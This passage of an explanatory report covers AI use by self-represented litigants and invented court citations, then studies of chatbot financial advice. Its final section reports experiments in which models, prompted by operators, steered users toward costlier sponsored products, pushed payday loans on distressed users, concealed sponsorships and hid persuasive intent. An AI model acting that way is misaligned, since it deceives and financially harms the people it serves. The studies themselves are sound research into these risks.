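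Debt doesn't explain the increase well. People who fall behind on payments usually go to court as defendants, yet the number of self-represented defendants fell. Cohen-Sasson also found that the share of self-represented litigants with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford to file, dropped from 42.3% before ChatGPT's release to 35.9% after it. The retreat from enforcement is a better explanation because it would produce more plaintiffs, but it can explain only the jump in 2025, and filings in fiscal 2024 were already 36% above the old average. AI probably accounts for a good part of the increase, but nobody has yet measured how much.

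### Whether the claims succeed

*The New Pro Se* (2026), Cohen-Sasson's own study, covers about 2.8 million federal filings and finds a similar rise, from 11.3% to 16.9%. It then compares complaints with and without signs of AI in 12,842 self-represented cases about civil rights and various federal statutes. Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on how uniform its sentence lengths were, how often it used words typical of AI writing and how varied its vocabulary was. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored high enough to be flagged as AI, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted their share from the results. After that correction, the flagged share was 13.9% among complaints that people wrote freely and 4.3% among those on standard court forms.

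Among the freely written complaints, the flagged ones looked more professional, with 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4 in the others, but they did worse in court. Judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases and 53.6% of the others, and 47.8% of the flagged cases ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39.0% of the others. Among cases that reached a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged ones and 8.4% of the unflagged ones. Only 47 flagged cases reached such a judgment, so one more win would have eliminated the difference.

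Shah and Levy, who did not separate cases by AI use, found little change in how self-represented cases end.

| Outcome of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days | Before AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by a judge | 60% | 63% |
| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | under 1% | under 1% |

Georgetown Law reads these figures as possible good news, because losses fell by 6 percentage points and settlements rose by 3. That leaves out dismissals, which rose and are much more common than losses. Together, dismissals and losses fell only slightly, from 79% to 76%. A stronger argument for Georgetown Law's view is that early settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, so several hundred more plaintiffs reached an agreement each quarter. Neither study counts a settlement as a win. The court data don't include the terms, so a settlement could be all that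 the plaintiff wanted or only a token payment.

Success rates can't show whether AI helps a given person, because AI also changes who sues. Suppose that 100 people sue without AI and 20 of them get a settlement. With AI, 25 of the same 100 settle, but another 80 people with weaker claims also sue, and 10 of them settle. The rate falls from 20% to 19%, even though AI helped the original group and 15 more people got settlements. The rate could also stay the same even if AI did harm, because AI might lead more people with strong claims to sue but damage some of those claims.

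Cohen-Sasson's comparison has the same weakness. The flagged complaints came more often from apparent first-time filers, who might have done worse anyway. They were probably also more recent on average, since AI use grew throughout the period. The comparison includes only finished cases, and recent cases that have already finished are more likely to be ones that judges dismissed early, so timing may explain part of the gap in dismissals.

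Accounts from judges and a lawyer suggest that AI sometimes damages a case. Judge Wilson, of a Washington state court, told Law360 that a two- or three-page story of who the person is and what they want would help her more than a brief full of law that doesn't apply. Wendy Beetlestone, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, sees people answer motions to dismiss with AI-written replies that explain why she should dismiss their own case. A defendant's lawyer told Law360 about a woman who filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently with AI. The court struck most of them and then dismissed her case, although he thought a lawyer could have won her something.

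Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, had more success. After about 80 lawyers and legal organisations had not taken his cases, he and his son used AI to sue four universities for racial discrimination in admissions. In one suit they have partly defeated a motion to dismiss. They have not yet won a remedy, but Cohen-Sasson notes that a hearing can be valuable even to someone who loses.

### Invented citations

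Some of the court decisions that chatbots invent end up in court filings. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* from 2023, in which a New York judge penalised two lawyers for a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of such cases. It listed 712 at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal-technology vendor Vaquill AI (2026). Hicks (2026) writes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most involve people representing themselves. The database misses many cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that judges overlook some fakes, don't mention others in their decisions,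 and mostly sit in state trial courts whose decisions are hard to find.

Counts also depend on the definition. In June, Charlotin had 74 Australian cases (The Straits Times, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). An Australian research centre has found 295, with self-represented people responsible for 81% (Hindustan Times, *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move*). The centre also counts cases involving real but irrelevant law and inaccurate AI-written witness statements.

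Penalties vary. In May 2026 a Louisiana judge fined a lawyer $1,000 over invented quotations and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. In Australia, the Fair Work Commission ordered a former Aldi employee to pay A$1,230 in costs. It found that he had relied on AI-generated arguments for an unfair dismissal claim he should have known would fail.

New York has a model rule that requires people who file AI-assisted documents to certify that they have checked them. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that where a judge adopts it, the rule applies to self-represented people as well as lawyers, which puts the burden on those least able to check. Free tools, including some built by Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, can help them find out whether a case exists, but relevance is harder to check. Judge Wilson received a document, probably from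 a chatbot, that accurately described law that had no bearing on the case.

### How courts are responding

If AI-drafted claims overload the courts, everyone who needs a judge may wait longer, including people who never use AI. Shah and Levy found no sign of this in federal courts up to 2025. The share of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days had not changed. But judges describe a growing strain. Wilson says that people who once filed one or two motions can now file ten in 20 minutes. In New Jersey's federal court, self-represented filings in the first 11 months of 2026 were more than 80% above 2024. James Boasberg, the chief federal trial judge in Washington, D.C., is less worried. He told Law360 that AI has made these filings longer but also more coherent, and that the only invented citations he has seen came from lawyers.

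AI isn't the only reason courts are crowded. Colorado's federal court expects 7,000 civil cases in 2026, twice its usual number, and Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) attributes this partly to a wave of petitions from immigration detainees.

In Germany, people can challenge cuts to their benefits in the social courts without a lawyer. UA.News' *Germany's social courts see surge in filings, some linked to AI* (2026) reports that urgent cases in eight courts in North Rhine-Westphalia rose from about 1,400 in the first quarter of 2025 to 3,600 a year later. One complaint in Potsdam ran to 800 pages, all of which judges have to process. The government had also tightened benefit sanctions, so some of the increase may reflect more people having reason to complain.

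The justice minister of Hesse has suggested a €15 fee for urgent complaints, but this would be a poor way to screen out weak claims. A claim for €1,000 with a 5% chance of success is worth €50 on average, so someone who did the sum would still file it. The fee could also deter a person with an excellent claim whose benefits have just stopped, whether or not they used AI. VdK, a social welfare association, instead proposes online forms with clear questions and a length limit. These would save judges' time without charging anyone, and they would collect the facts that Wilson says she needs. A strict page limit could still hurt someone with a complicated case, so judges would need to allow exceptions.

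Most Australian courts have started by issuing guidance on responsible AI use and reserve measures such as costs orders for worse cases. In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council has proposed that witnesses in civil cases declare that AI did not generate or influence the content of their statements, according to TRT Haber's *İngiltere'de yargıya yapay zeka uyarısı*. Some American states keep lists of vexatious litigants, people who repeatedly bring meritless or harassing cases. California has added more than twice as many names so far in 2026 as in 2022. These lists target people who misuse the courts, so they burden others less than a general fee would. But someone whose chatbot keeps telling them they have a strong case could be listed despite acting in good faith.

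Courts are also turning to AI. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that NCSC and a partner organisation are offering courts nationwide an AI tool for diverting cases, to help them manage their caseloads. Shah and Levy raise the possibility of a new lower court that would sort the simplest cases mostly with AI. Such a system could give people with small claims a quick answer, but if it turned away a good claim, the claimant might not know how to object.

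AI has also introduced errors into judges' orders. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi case in which a law clerk used AI to draft a judge's order. The order cited a decision that doesn't exist and misidentified the parties. In October 2026 an appeals court threw out the judge's later injunction and reassigned the case to another judge. The parties had lawyers who could spot the errors and appeal. A person whose only adviser is a chatbot would find that much harder.

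## How good AI advice on saving and investing is

Bad advice about savings can go unnoticed for decades, and more people seem to ask chatbots about money than about elections or the law. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 1,000 US adults and found that 48% had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the previous three months. The national share is probably lower, because the researchers recruited through Prolific, the paid-research website that JUSTICE also used. The Wealth Advisor's *Turning to AI For Money Advice Has Risks, Top-Ranked Advisor Says* reports a figure from the finance company Intuit Credit Karma that 66% of people who had used generative AI had used it for financial advice. If about half of American adults use chatbots, as Pew found, that would be about a third of all adults. *Biased echoes*, by Winder, Hildebrand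 and Hartmann, cites a figure that 22% of private investors in Britain with more than £10,000 invested had asked ChatGPT for financial advice.

### What the advice has to settle

A household needs a cash reserve so that a broken boiler or a lost job doesn't force it to borrow or to sell investments at a bad moment. If it has debts, it should usually pay them off before investing when the interest is higher than the return it can expect. It also has to decide how much of its income to save, how much of its savings to hold in stocks, and what fees to accept. A 1% annual fee that lowers the return from 5% to 4% reduces what $50,000 grows to in 30 years by a quarter, from about $216,000 to about $162,000. Retired people have to decide how fast to spend their savings without knowing how long they will live.

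Economists usually judge these choices against life-cycle theory, which assumes that people prefer a steady standard of living to years of plenty followed by years of want. Since pay is uneven and eventually stops, people should save while they earn well, draw on their reserve if they lose a job, and spend their savings in old age. For stocks, the simplest version of the theory gives a formula that the economist Robert Merton derived in 1969:

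share in stocks = (expected return above the safe rate) ÷ (risk aversion × variance)

Risk aversion measures how strongly a person dislikes uncertainty, and 4 is a moderate value. Volatility is the typical size of the yearly swings in stock returns, and variance is its square. Suppose stocks return an average of 4 percentage points a year more than a safe asset, with a volatility of 18%. For someone with a risk aversion of 4, the share in stocks is then 0.04 ÷ (4 × 0.18²) = 0.04 ÷ 0.1296, or about 31%.

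This is a share of total wealth, which includes future pay. Take a young woman who has saved $50,000 and whose future pay is worth $950,000 today. If her job is secure, her pay works like a large safe asset. The formula gives 31% of her $1 million in stocks, or about $309,000. She has only $50,000 to invest, so all of it should go into stocks. At 60 she might have $600,000 saved and $100,000 of pay to come. The formula then gives about $216,000 in stocks, which is 36% of her savings.

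Now suppose that the young woman works for a stockbroker and that a third of the value of her future pay rises and falls with the market. Her job already exposes her to about $317,000 of stock-market risk, which is more than the amount the formula gives, so she should own no stocks. More generally, Choukhmane and colleagues say that the right share in stocks is lower for people whose pay moves with stock returns.

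If someone with $50,000 asks a chatbot how much to put in stocks without mentioning their age or job, the right answer could therefore be anything from none to all. The formula is too simple to follow literally, because it ignores the need for a cash reserve. A young worker who has all her money in stocks and loses her job during a crash has to sell when prices are low.

### A thousand people's questions, followed for a lifetime

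Most tests of AI financial advice use questions written by researchers. Choukhmane and colleagues instead asked each survey respondent to write three prompts, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. The descriptions averaged 43 words and each question averaged 27. Only 34% of the descriptions included a dollar amount. After removing vague and apparently AI-written responses, the researchers had prompts from 952 people.

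They then simulated 1,000 lives. Each simulated person starts work at 22 with no savings, retires at 65 and dies by 90. Every year has four steps:

1. A program picks a prompt by a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the figures in it with the simulated person's own.
2. GPT-5.2 answers in up to 200 words.
3. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converts the answer into dollar amounts to spend, keep safe or invest.
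4. The program draws investment returns and changes in pay, sometimes including a job loss, and these determine where the person starts the next year.

One simulated 26-year-old earned $68,810 and had $24,380 saved. The prompt for that year came from someone who wanted to go out more without sacrificing their savings. GPT-5.2 suggested an emergency fund covering three to six months of essential expenses, automatic investing, and a separate account for fun. GPT-5 Mini converted this advice into $44,378 of spending and $17,845 of saving, of which $12,445 went into diversified stock funds.

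Simulated people who followed the advice every year came much closer to the theory than the respondents did in real life. A third of the respondents owned no stocks, and more than 20% in every age group had less than $10,000 in financial assets. Almost all the simulated people owned stocks and had passed $10,000 by age 30, and they typically retired with over $1 million. Their share in stocks averaged about 65% and declined after about age 45. Many also held small amounts of individual stocks, crypto or gold. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

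This comparison makes the advice look too good, because the simulated people follow it for their whole lives. Applying one round of advice to the respondents' actual finances raised the share who owned stocks by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

The simulation also doesn't allow borrowing, although "debt" was one of the most prominent words in the prompts. It can't show how often a chatbot would help someone like the man who wanted to invest his inheritance while he owed money on a credit card. In one example from Choukhmane and colleagues, GPT-5.2 told a young worker to pay off high-interest debt before investing, though the worker hadn't mentioned any. In other tests, chatbots gave less help to people in difficulty. Gies College of Business (2026) describes a man who had used up his savings on cancer bills and was withdrawing money from his retirement account. ChatGPT responded compassionately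 and said such a withdrawal should be a last resort, but offered no other practical solution. Kiplinger's *We Gave AI Chatbots 5 Financial Challenges. Here's How They Did* found the advice for a 35-year-old earning $65,000 sound in theory, but paying off debt, building a reserve and saving for retirement all at once would have been hard on that salary.

### Where the advice departs from the theory

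GPT-5.2's advice was worst when a person's circumstances changed. In the simulation, losing a job cut income by about half, and people who followed the advice cut their spending by about as much, even if they had large savings. Under the theory, people with large savings would hardly have cut their spending. The advice had been to build a reserve, but cutting spending this much defeats the reserve's purpose.

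In retirement, more than 98% of the withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings a year, a common rule of thumb, while the theoretical benchmark was almost always higher. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the retiree wants. The benchmark assumes no wish to leave an inheritance, so withdrawing less may suit retirees who want to leave one, but the prompts rarely included that goal.

The advice also let portfolios drift. If stocks make up 60% of a portfolio and gain 30% while everything else stays flat, their share grows to 66%, and an investor who still wants 60% has to sell some. GPT-5.2 mostly told people where to put new savings and left their existing holdings alone, so their portfolios drifted about twice as much as those of real households.

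The researchers wrote an "academic" prompt to find out how much of this was due to the questions. It gave the person's full finances, stated assumptions about returns and taxes, and told GPT-5.2 to act as a professional adviser. With this prompt, spending fell less after a job loss, and retirees spent more of their savings. The portfolios drifted as much as before, so that fault seems to come from the model.

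### Who gets which advice

The researchers reran the simulation using only one group's prompts each time. Pay, job losses and market returns were the same in every run, so any difference in wealth came from the prompts and the answers to them.

| Whose prompts | Wealth at age 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People who got any of five financial literacy questions wrong, compared with those who got all five right | About $46,000 (4.1%) less | Smaller share in stocks |
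| People who had not used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | About $100,000 (5.7%) less | Lower saving |
| Women, compared with men | About $60,000 (4.1%) less | Smaller share in stocks |

The dollar estimates of the literacy and gender gaps are imprecise. In the March 2026 version of the paper, Choukhmane and colleagues report standard errors of about $26,000 for the literacy gap and $31,000 for the gender gap, so each gap is a little under two standard errors. The percentage gaps are statistically clearer.

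People with less wealth at 60 are also not always worse off. People with less money in stocks lose less in a crash, and people who save less have more to spend when they are young. GPT-5.2 advised saving so much that its advice fits the theory only if people value next year's spending about 3% more than this year's. The lower saving rates recommended to people new to AI may therefore have been closer to what the theory supports.

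### How much depends on one answer about risk

*One Size Fits None* (2026) found that AI investment advice depends mainly on how much risk clients say they will accept, and little on their age, income or how long they will invest. Risk tolerance matters, since doubling risk aversion in the formula halves the share in stocks. But age and job security can matter even more, as the young woman's case shows, and people describe their attitude to risk inconsistently.

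A national survey asked the same Americans a question about risk in 2007 and again in 2009, and 41% chose a different one of its four answers the second time. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave the profiles of 800 of these households to seven recent models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Mistral Large 4, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). They sent each profile once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, changing nothing else. For households that had changed their answer, the recommended share in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Sending an identical prompt twice moved it by at most 4.2 points.

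Bakshi and colleagues also calculated how much weight an adviser should give a client's answer. The correlation between people's two answers was 0.47, and facts such as age and income explained 0.21 of the variation. The part of an answer that those facts don't explain should therefore get a weight of (0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21), or about 0.33. If a client's answer is one step more cautious than her circumstances would suggest, the adviser should treat her as about a third of a step more cautious. This weight may be too low, because the 2008 crash came between the two surveys and some people had probably changed their minds. But the models reacted about as strongly to answers from a different group who repeated the question after six months with no crisis in between.

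Warning the models that a client's answer was unreliable led them to advise people who had refused all risk to put 22% in stocks instead of 4%, overriding a clear instruction. Asking one clarifying question worked much better. In a scripted test, it cut the average swing in their advice from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client corrected a mistaken answer, and the models still adjusted their advice when the client confirmed a real change.

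### Which investments chatbots choose

Even with the right share in stocks, an investor can choose badly among them. Winder and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000 for people aged 15, 30 and 50 with low, medium or high tolerance for risk. They compared the answers with a fund that holds stocks from around the world at a fee of 0.07% a year. The chatbots' portfolios had more of all five risks that the researchers measured:

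- **Country:** over 93% of the stocks were American, compared with 59% in the world fund.
- **Industry:** the portfolios held more technology and consumer companies.
- **Trend chasing:** up to 28% of the money went into the three most heavily traded stocks of recent months, compared with 9%.
- **Stock picking:** over 51% went into individual stocks or funds whose managers pick them, compared with none.
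- **Fees:** they were higher than the world fund's.

Over the next 18 months, ChatGPT's and Gemini's portfolios did about as well as the world fund after adjusting for volatility, while Copilot's did worse. Winder and colleagues attribute the good results to a boom in technology stocks, so the same portfolios would lose money if those stocks fell.

When the researchers told ChatGPT to avoid common mistakes such as poor diversification and active management, the American share fell to about 80% and trend chasing dropped to the world fund's level. Telling it only to avoid management fees helped much less. However, the investors who most need the advice are less likely to know which mistakes to name.

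These models are old, and GPT-5.2 mostly recommended diversified funds to Choukhmane's simulated people. However, the models' age may not fully explain the difference, because Winder and colleagues found similar risks when they repeated the test with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts also differed. Winder and colleagues asked for a table of names and ticker symbols, which invites a list of individual stocks, while Choukhmane's respondents mostly asked in general terms.

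### When different advice is unfair

Some of the gap between men and women came from what they wrote. Men more often mentioned stocks and strategy, while women more often mentioned debt and safe accounts. To separate this from any effect of stating a gender, Choukhmane and colleagues took the 83% of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". The recommended share in stock funds in a given year was 1.50 percentage points lower for women's prompts with the female label than for men's prompts with the male label. The writing accounted for 0.96 points of this difference and the label for 0.54. Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, describes this as a split of the $60,000 wealth gap, but the experiment measured only single-year recommendations and can't show how much of that gap is due to the label. Labels for race had almost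 no effect.

A comparison of seven chatbots found larger differences. Researchers at the University of Georgia and the University of Rome Tor Vergata gave the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity the same three cases, changing only the person's race and gender. Quartz (2026) reports that the tests took place during one week in August 2025 but doesn't give the model versions. The free versions have changed since then.

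For a family of four with an income of $100,000 and no mortgage, the chatbots recommended emergency funds ranging from $19,500 to $37,500. If the family spends $6,000 a month, that is just over three to just over six months' expenses, close to the usual rule of thumb. University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* adds that ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger funds for women and African Americans. It also reports that all seven chatbots recommended withdrawing 4% a year in retirement, whatever the profile, while Quartz reports that two suggested 5% for some groups.

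The most striking difference was in investing. For a cautious 30-year-old with $300,000, DeepSeek recommended putting 75% in bonds if the person was an African American man and 30% if the person was white, a difference of $135,000. Repeating a prompt can change the answer by chance, but in Choukhmane's test of GPT-5.2 the stock share typically varied by only about 6.5 percentage points.

The stock-share formula suggests that advice should differ when people differ in age, savings, job security or attitude to risk. Choukhmane told Vereckey that men and women should sometimes get different advice because their life expectancy and income risk differ. A longer life is a good reason to save more or spend more slowly in retirement, but not an obvious reason to own fewer stocks. Greater risk aversion would be a reason to own fewer, but the chatbot can ask users about that. Using a group average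 is defensible only when nothing better is available, and the chatbot should then tell the user it is assuming this.

DeepSeek's bond advice fails this test. The prompts already gave the person's age, income, family and low tolerance for risk. Swarn Chatterjee, one of the researchers, suggests that a model might assume a minority man would take longer to find a new job. If that were true of this man, a larger emergency fund and perhaps fewer stocks would make sense. But Meta AI recommended more stocks for the African American man than for anyone else, so the two chatbots can't both have responded correctly to his job prospects.

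### Why better models may not close the gap

A better model can make better use of the facts in a prompt, but it can't use facts that the user leaves out. Vereckey gives a typical question: "Where should I invest starting with $50 and consistently adding $25 a month after?" The user doesn't mention their age, job, debts or what the money is for. A better model can tailor its advice to someone who gives all these details, but it still has only a general answer for someone who doesn't. The gap in quality between the advice these two users get could even grow while both get better advice than before.

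*What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports that people with low financial literacy gave less information about their finances. They may not know which facts matter, much as the Glasgow tenant didn't know to mention the deposit scheme. A chatbot can make up for this by asking good questions. The lifetime simulation didn't allow a conversation, so it may overstate the gaps that would remain after such questions.

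Another solution is to get the facts from a source other than the user. Quartz notes that ChatGPT users can now connect their bank accounts, which could reveal a credit card debt they forgot to mention. But BenefitsPRO's *ChatGPT to bring tailored financial guidance to the masses* (2026) points out that this doesn't capture all of a person's circumstances. A bank balance doesn't show, for example, whether someone expects to lose their job or wants to leave money to their children.

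### Compared with a human adviser

About 40% of Americans have worked with a human adviser, according to Blumberg. Many American advisers charge about 1% of a client's savings each year. That is $500 on savings of $50,000 and $10,000 on $1 million, so advisers have good reason to prefer wealthy clients. A chatbot costs little or nothing, and the people it could help most are often those with too little money to interest an adviser.

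Paid human advisers can give bad advice too. Choukhmane and colleagues cite research on advisers' high costs, poor recommendations, misconduct and conflicts of interest. Other studies have found that human advisers also treat men and women differently. Bakshi and colleagues cite evidence that an AI model's advice responded about three times as strongly to stated risk tolerance as human advice did. Human advisers may be better at discounting an unreliable answer about risk tolerance, but they may also pay less attention to the client, since other research has found that they often give similar portfolios to people with different profiles.

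*Got Money Questions?* (Jain, 2026) reports that clients of certified financial planners received more comprehensive services, and that using AI did not reduce people's financial anxiety. More services don't necessarily mean better results, but a planner may deal with insurance, taxes and a will, which the AI studies mostly leave out. Tim de Silva, one of Choukhmane's co-authors, told Blumberg that AI is better than asking friends and family or doing a simple internet search. This is plausible, but their study did not test it, because it compared the AI's advice only with what people already did.

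### Whether people follow the advice

The lifetime simulations assume that people do everything the chatbot recommends. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 actually responded to AI advice. All had workplace pensions in which they bore the investment risk. They first divided a hypothetical pension among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. They then saw either an aggressive recommendation from GPT-4 Turbo or a cautious one from GPT-4o, and could change their choices.

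Most participants (81%) changed their portfolios. Among those who did, 95% moved towards the recommendation, on average about halfway. Overall, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to people's final portfolios. A short explanation of the reasoning had no detectable effect on how far people followed the recommendation.

If people followed Choukhmane's chatbot advice to the same extent, the $60,000 gender gap would shrink to very roughly $22,000, and much of the benefit would disappear too. But the Korean participants hadn't asked for advice, and people who go to a chatbot with a question may follow its advice more closely.

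Participants who got the aggressive recommendation ended up with higher expected returns and more risk, but no detectable improvement in return for the risk they took. Those who wrongly believed their own portfolio was better than the AI's moved less towards its advice. Following advice only partway can protect people from a bad recommendation if they can tell which parts are bad. Choukhmane and colleagues cite early evidence from an AI-powered investment service whose users acted on its recommendations. The more those users intervened, the worse their returns were for the risk they took.

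## How AI advisers and agents can steer or lose a household's money

When GPT-5.2 advised the thousand simulated savers, nobody had told it to favour a particular company's funds. A bank or fund company could profit from such an instruction, and its customers could lose a lot without noticing. Suppose two funds track the same index, which returns 5% a year, but one charges 0.1% a year and the other 1%. Over 30 years, $10,000 grows to about $42,000 in the cheap fund and about $32,400 in the expensive one. A saver in the expensive fund gives up about $9,600 and gets nothing in return, yet the fees differ by only about $90 in the first year.

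### How payment can shape an answer

A free chatbot still has to bring in money. Advertisers may pay to appear beside its answers, a fund company may pay its operator a commission on each sale, or a bank may run the chatbot to sell its own products. These arrangements create a conflict of interest when the answer that earns the operator the most money isn't the best one for the user.

The company that runs a chatbot writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's question and that the user normally never sees. The company can use one sentence of it to instruct the model to favour certain products. A developer can also reward the model during training for answers that lead to sales, which leaves no written instruction to find.

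Either way, the saver sees only a paragraph recommending the 1% fund, perhaps for its long record or convenient app. An honest adviser might give the same reasons, so the saver can learn little about the motive from the answer. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites the writer Alberto Romano's point that users can't check for such adjustments without access to the training data or process.

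Models also recommend some products far more than others even when, as far as anyone knows, nobody has paid for the promotion. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 16,200 investment prompts, running each prompt five times. The models repeatedly recommended a few companies, such as Apple and Microsoft. Their allocations averaged more than 0.9 on the Gini index, which is 0 when every product gets an equal share and close to 1 when a few get nearly everything. Gemini 1.5 Flash named only 12 different mutual funds. Prompts meant to remove the bias failed to do so.

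These models are old, and recommending the same few investments isn't always bad advice. Apple and Microsoft are among the largest companies in the world, so an ordinary index fund holds a lot of both, and a model that kept naming the same few cheap index funds would serve most savers well. But if a company had paid for a model to favor certain investments, the model's recommendations could look much the same to an outsider. More recent studies have therefore given models a commercial motive and measured how their advice changed.

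In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as a travel assistant, with a system prompt that encouraged but did not require them to favour sponsored airlines. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as an otherwise similar one. Eighteen of the models recommended it more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). In a related test, Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time.

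These rates show what a company could get a model to do, not what the public apps do now. Users can also reduce the steering by first asking for a neutral comparison table. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight test with ten open models. Asking for the table cut the rate at which the models recommended the sponsored flight from 47% to 1%, probably because a table puts the two prices side by side.

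A table may not help someone who needs to hear about options that no sponsor sells. Maier and colleagues also tested models using a system prompt with instructions to promote payday lenders and a user who described being in financial distress. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted the loans in all 200 replies, and the ten open models did so in 96% of theirs. Maier and colleagues counted any reply that mentioned a lender or a payday loan as promotion, but a check of 30 replies suggested that very few were warnings. In the original study by Wu and colleagues, the newer GPT-5.1 recommended such loans 71% of the time.

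### An experiment with a better and a worse fund

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested whether people follow such advice, using participants recruited through Prolific in April and May 2026. Of the 3,700 people in the final sample, 2,300 played investors and the rest played banks or human advisers.

In each of six rounds, investors had 100 units of play money (400 units were worth £1) and decided how much to put into an index fund. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same fictitious index. Provider A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value, while Provider B took 6 units and 3%.

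For someone who invested all 100 units, fees left (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2 units with A and (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2 with B. The market then multiplied both by the same amount, so B was better whatever the market did. For someone who invested 66 units or fewer, A was always better. Each investor therefore had a right choice that didn't depend on luck or their attitude to risk.

Some investors chose without advice. Others chatted with a human adviser, who earned £2.50 if they chose the fund the adviser had to promote. The rest chatted with GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had instructed to promote either A or B, chosen at random. The model could identify the better fund 99% of the time when asked directly, so any bad advice came from the instruction, not ignorance. Some of these investors saw the chatbot labelled neutrally as an "AI advisor", while others learned that it came from their bank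 and that a participant playing the bank would earn a bonus depending on their choice.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

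Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one.

Disclosing the bank's interest did not detectably weaken its chatbot's influence. But the disclosure didn't tell investors which fund would earn the bank its bonus. A warning attached to that fund might have worked better.

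Lay people paid on commission steered investors clearly less than the bank's chatbot did, whichever fund they promoted. The comparison with people who had worked as financial advisers is less certain, because only 200 investors talked to one. When promoting the worse fund, these advisers were nearly as effective as the chatbots, and the difference could be due to chance. A bank that replaced commissioned advisers with a chatbot might not steer each customer much more strongly, but it could reach many more at little extra cost.

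Investors who did well on their own were still easy to mislead. Among those who invested 67 units or more, 88% chose the better fund without advice, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Some of the 88% may have just picked the fund with the lower percentage fee, which was the right choice for them. Those who invested less gained the most from a chatbot instructed to promote the better fund, choosing it at least 74% of the time, compared with only 28% on their own.

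The experiment may exaggerate how easily a chatbot could mislead people about their real savings. At the experiment's fees and average returns, choosing the worse fund cost an investor less than 9 pence, so investors had little reason to check the chatbot's sums. They most often sent only one message. People with $10,000 at stake would have more reason to check, but they would also face many more funds, with fees that are harder to compare. They also couldn't rely on sensing that something was wrong, since investors in the experiment rated the neutral chatbot 3.75 out of 5 when it promoted the worse fund, compared with 4.08 when it promoted the better one.

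It also seems to matter whether a company sells space near the answer or influence over the answer itself. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were sponsored. When a search engine ranked those books near the top, 22% of its users chose one. The share was only slightly higher, at 27%, with a chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade users to choose sponsored books, the share rose to 61%, and adding "Sponsored" labels and an advance warning did not significantly reduce it. With a chatbot also told to hide its intent, 41% still chose a sponsored book, and only 15% of its users reported any bias. Choosing a book is a matter of taste, so these people didn't necessarily choose badly,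 but the gap between 27% and 61% suggests how much a company could gain by letting sponsors influence the answer.

### What AI companies do about advertising and bank data

In *Test af annoncer i ChatGPT* (2026), which announced the first ads in February, OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that each ad is labelled and kept separate from the answer, and that advertisers never see conversations. The ads appear on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. OpenAI matches advertisers' submissions to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and ads the user has responded to. Free users can opt out of ads if they accept fewer messages a day.

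The policy keeps ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". Its examples don't include money, although parts of finance are heavily regulated, so it's unclear whether a question about retirement savings can trigger an ad for a fund.

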